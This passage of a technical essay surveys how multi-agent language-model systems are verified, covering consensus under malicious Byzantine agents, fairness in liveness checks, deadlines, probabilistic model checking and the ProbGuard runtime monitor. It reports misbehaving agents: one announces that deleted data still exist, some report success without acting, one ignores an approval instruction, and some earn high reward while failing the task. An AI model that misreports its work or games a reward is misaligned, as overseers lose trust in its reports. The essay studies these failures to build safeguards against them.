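In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models on staffing decisions. Each agent held one private fact and could explain its estimate to the others. In a task with four agents, 223 of 240 groups ended with all estimates within one worker of each other. In a harder task, where six agents held overlapping facts, only 100 of 240 groups did. Gao never told the agents to agree, so the groups that fell outside this range weren't failing to follow an instruction. Current models can probably settle on an arbitrary number easily, but agreement still seems unreliable when it depends on interpreting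 the same information in the same way.

### Filtering what the agents read

Classical algorithms can help even weak models agree. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and a varying number of Byzantine agents. The Byzantine agents tried to split the group by proposing numbers near 0 or 50. The groups often failed to agree even when fewer than a third of the agents were Byzantine, although a correct algorithm exists for that case.

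The researchers then added a filter, an ordinary program that sorts the proposed numbers and removes the $f$ lowest and the $f$ highest before an agent reads them. If at most $f$ agents are Byzantine, every remaining number lies within the range of the honest proposals. A number above all the honest ones could remain only if the filter had removed $f$ others at least as high, and all $f+1$ of these numbers would have to come from Byzantine agents.

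| Byzantine agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter ($f = 6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, but other tests gave similar results. The filter added little on a network where each agent heard from only some of the others, because groups on that network usually agreed without it.

The filter guarantees only what the agents read. The classical proof that the group converges also requires a fixed rule for calculating the next proposal, but here a language model chose the proposal. The 100% figure is therefore an experimental result, and the opponents were easy because they pushed towards the extremes that the filter removes. If a team needs only some common value, an ordinary program can apply both the filter and the fixed rule.

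### Why liveness checks need fairness

A liveness check has to exclude executions in which a possible step simply never happens. van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, distinguish several assumptions that do this:

- **Progress:** the system never stops while some step is possible.
- **Weak fairness:** if a step stays possible from some moment on, it eventually happens.
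- **Strong fairness:** if a step becomes possible again and again, it eventually happens.

Suppose a reviewer can approve or reject a draft, and the writer revises it after each rejection. Approval isn't possible while the writer is revising, so weak fairness allows the reviewer to reject forever. Strong fairness rules this out, and the checker can then confirm that the reviewer eventually approves a draft.

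The same assumption is reasonable for a network that sometimes loses messages, because each new attempt has some chance of arriving. Applied to a reviewer, it means that even an incompetent writer will eventually get approval, which may well be false and would be undesirable if true. Xia and colleagues left liveness out of their checks because of loops like this one.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner call a liveness result that assumes fairness a conditional guarantee, which doesn't hold if the system doesn't behave fairly. They add that ordinary implementations tend not to be fair, though nearly all satisfy progress.

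Agents can fail even to make progress. In the dining philosophers tests by Hasan and BusiReddyGari, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of the runs where agents took turns, largely because it kept choosing to wait until time ran out. Agents that acted at random never failed in this setting.

Tool calls can also stall while waiting for input, such as a password or a confirmation. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found 1,345 such calls in public records of agents' work. They built a program that detects these waits and reports them to the agent. In their tests, it caught 85% of the waits and raised no false alarms.

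### Deadlines instead of "eventually"

The most practical remedy is to replace "eventually" with a deadline. "The group decides within ten rounds" is a safety property, since we can tell from a finite log that the group missed the deadline. An ordinary program can also count the rounds and end the discussion.

Bollig and colleagues use a round limit in a workflow where two language models compare medical diagnoses until they agree. The limit ends the loop but can't make the models agree, so the designer has to decide what happens if they still disagree, such as having a doctor take over.

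Some obligations require a specific follow-up step, such as reading a file back after writing it. *Soteria* (2026) has the agent write a plan first, then checks that every path to a successful finish includes the required steps. On one benchmark, agents completed 9.3% to 18.6% of tasks this way, depending on the model, and violated no rules. The best agent without the check completed 30.2% of tasks, but only 11.6% without a violation.

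### How likely is a violation?

TLC treats a choice that an agent makes once in a million runs the same as one it makes every time. This helps find errors, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose the writing agent from the earlier publishing team can publish drafts itself, and only its prompt tells it to wait for approval. It ignores this instruction for one draft in 1,000. The model needs two states, "clean" and "breached":

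| From | To clean | To breached |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Breached | 0 | 1 |

The probability of a breach within $n$ drafts is

$$1 - 0.999^n,$$

which is about 9.5% for 100 drafts and 63% for 1,000.

This model is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current state. A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, does this kind of calculation for much larger models. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), researchers have used the method for 25 years, including on randomized consensus protocols. The method can also replace some fairness assumptions. If a reviewer approves each draft with probability 0.3, an endless series of rejections has probability zero, and the chance of ten rejections in a row is $0.7^{10}$, or about 2.8%.

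In a group of agents, the order of the steps also matters, and its probabilities are usually unknown. A Markov decision process assigns no probabilities to the order, so the checker finds the highest probability of a violation over all possible orders. For example, suppose the version check meant to prevent a lost update exists only in the prompts, and each agent forgets it once in 1,000 writes. However rarely the agents forget, the highest probability of losing an update is still 1, because in the worst order both agents check the version before either writes.

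### Learning the probabilities from logs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns a Markov chain from an agent's logs and uses it to warn of danger. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each state records whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time is up. ProbGuard estimates the probability of moving from one state to another by counting how often that happens in the logs. For instance, it estimates a 31/184 chance, or about 17%, that an agent in the kitchen turns the stove on in the next step.

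While the agent works, ProbGuard uses PRISM's calculations to look up the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. These are the results for an agent running GPT-4o-mini in a simulated household:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
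| stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

With the strictest stopping rule, at least 87% of runs ended with neither an unsafe outcome nor a finished task. Warning the agent was a better compromise, with about as many completed tasks as the loosest stopping rule and half as many unsafe outcomes.

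The threshold has to be chosen carefully. Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator that uses no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives, but it raised them on 75% of these drives at 0.5 and on all of them at 0.7.

ProbGuard learned each chain from only 30 runs, which was enough to give useful warnings but not to establish that a violation is rare. An agent that commits no violation in 30 independent runs could still have a true violation rate of almost 10% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is at most one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a violation. Wang and colleagues calculate that certifying their household estimates to within ten percentage points would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs per task.

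More runs would not help if the chain leaves out something important. An agent that has failed twice may be more likely to take a shortcut than one on its first attempt, but a chain that doesn't record failures gives both the same probability of doing so. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes a test that compares the chain with one that also remembers the previous state, and withholds any conclusion if the longer memory predicts the logs sufficiently better. The test accepted all 30 sets of logs that came from a simple chain and rejected all 15 that needed more memory. All of these logs were synthetic, so the results don't show how many real agents would pass.

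### Probabilities that expire

Learned probabilities apply to a particular prompt and version of the language model. In the agreement game, some prompts mentioned that malicious agents might be present, although none were. Removing this remark raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 59.1% to 75.4%.

The model can also change without notice. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on the same named version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. An effect that was strong in May was absent from all eight June runs, and the only plausible explanation the researchers could find was a silent update. This single case suggests that an estimate can become useless within a month.

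The tool in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes each reachable state to the language model and records the action it chooses, instead of estimating the agent's choices from logs. It then passes the resulting formal model to Storm. The result is exact for the language model and prompts used, but the method works only for agents without memory, and an update to the agent would still require a new check.

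Developers can allow for some of this uncertainty by using a range. If the writer ignores its instruction in somewhere between one in 2,000 and one in 200 drafts, the risk over 100 drafts is between about 5% and 39%. Developers can also repeat the measurements whenever the prompt or the model changes, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends for language models in general. But if a program can block the bad step, that is better than estimating how often the step happens, because the block works for every version of the model.

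### When every check passes and the result is bad

Suppose a clinic has booked 400 patients for vaccination. One agent reads the bookings and requests vaccine, another approves the cost, and a third places the order. The vaccine comes in packs of ten doses, so the first agent works out that the clinic needs 40 packs, but it writes only "40". The third agent reads this as 40 doses and orders four packs.

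| Invariant | Result |
|---|---|
| Every order has an approval for the current version of the request | holds |
| No request leads to more than one order | holds |
| No order costs more than the approved amount | holds |
| No agent finishes with a lock or an unread message | holds |

The clinic has no vaccine for 360 of its patients, although the search, the monitor and the agents' coordination all worked as intended. An ordinary program could enforce an added invariant that the clinic orders at least one dose per booking. But someone has to think of that invariant first, and it would not catch an order for the wrong vaccine.

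A measure can easily leave out the purpose of the work. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), agents could earn a high reward in runs where none of them ate.

Success messages can mislead in the same way. Yang and colleagues tested 156 commands that normally ask the user a question, with nobody able to answer. Eighteen reported success without performing the requested action. In another example, a script deleted a database and reported success, and the agent then announced that the data were still there. The invariant "every completed step reported success" would hold in that run. A better condition would test the effect, such as whether the data still exist, and a program has to check it independently.

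### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Agents can also satisfy agreement and still be wrong. In Gao's harder staffing task, two of the six facts described the same contract in different units, and two others described a contract that was added and then cancelled. The right answer counts the first contract once and leaves out the second. When the agents could share only their numerical estimates, 38 of 240 groups agreed, 37 of them on a wrong answer.

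*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that 1,913 of 2,677 recorded runs with a flawed group decision contained premature consensus, in which agents settled on an answer without checking it independently. In 571 runs, an early answer set the direction of the discussion and later rounds did not change it.

Sharing reasons helped a great deal in Gao's tests. In the harder task, 92 of the 240 groups that shared explanations agreed on an accurate answer, while only one group did so when sharing numbers alone. But free text is much harder to model than a message that carries only a label or a number. I think a protocol should usually carry both, with labels for the programs that enforce the rules and explanations for the agents that have to judge the content.

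Agents can also assess each other's answers before using them. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent scores the answers it receives, discards the lowest-scoring ones if it rates them below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The researchers compared this with an older method that relies on each sender's stated confidence, using groups of seven agents in which one was malicious and always claimed complete confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, with every agent connected to every other, average accuracy fell from 69% to 14% with the confidence-based method and stayed at 69.5% with the scoring method.

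The new method therefore protected the agents from a liar but did not make them more accurate on average. It also relies on language models to recognise good answers, so if all the agents misread a contract in the same way, they may give the wrong answer the highest score.
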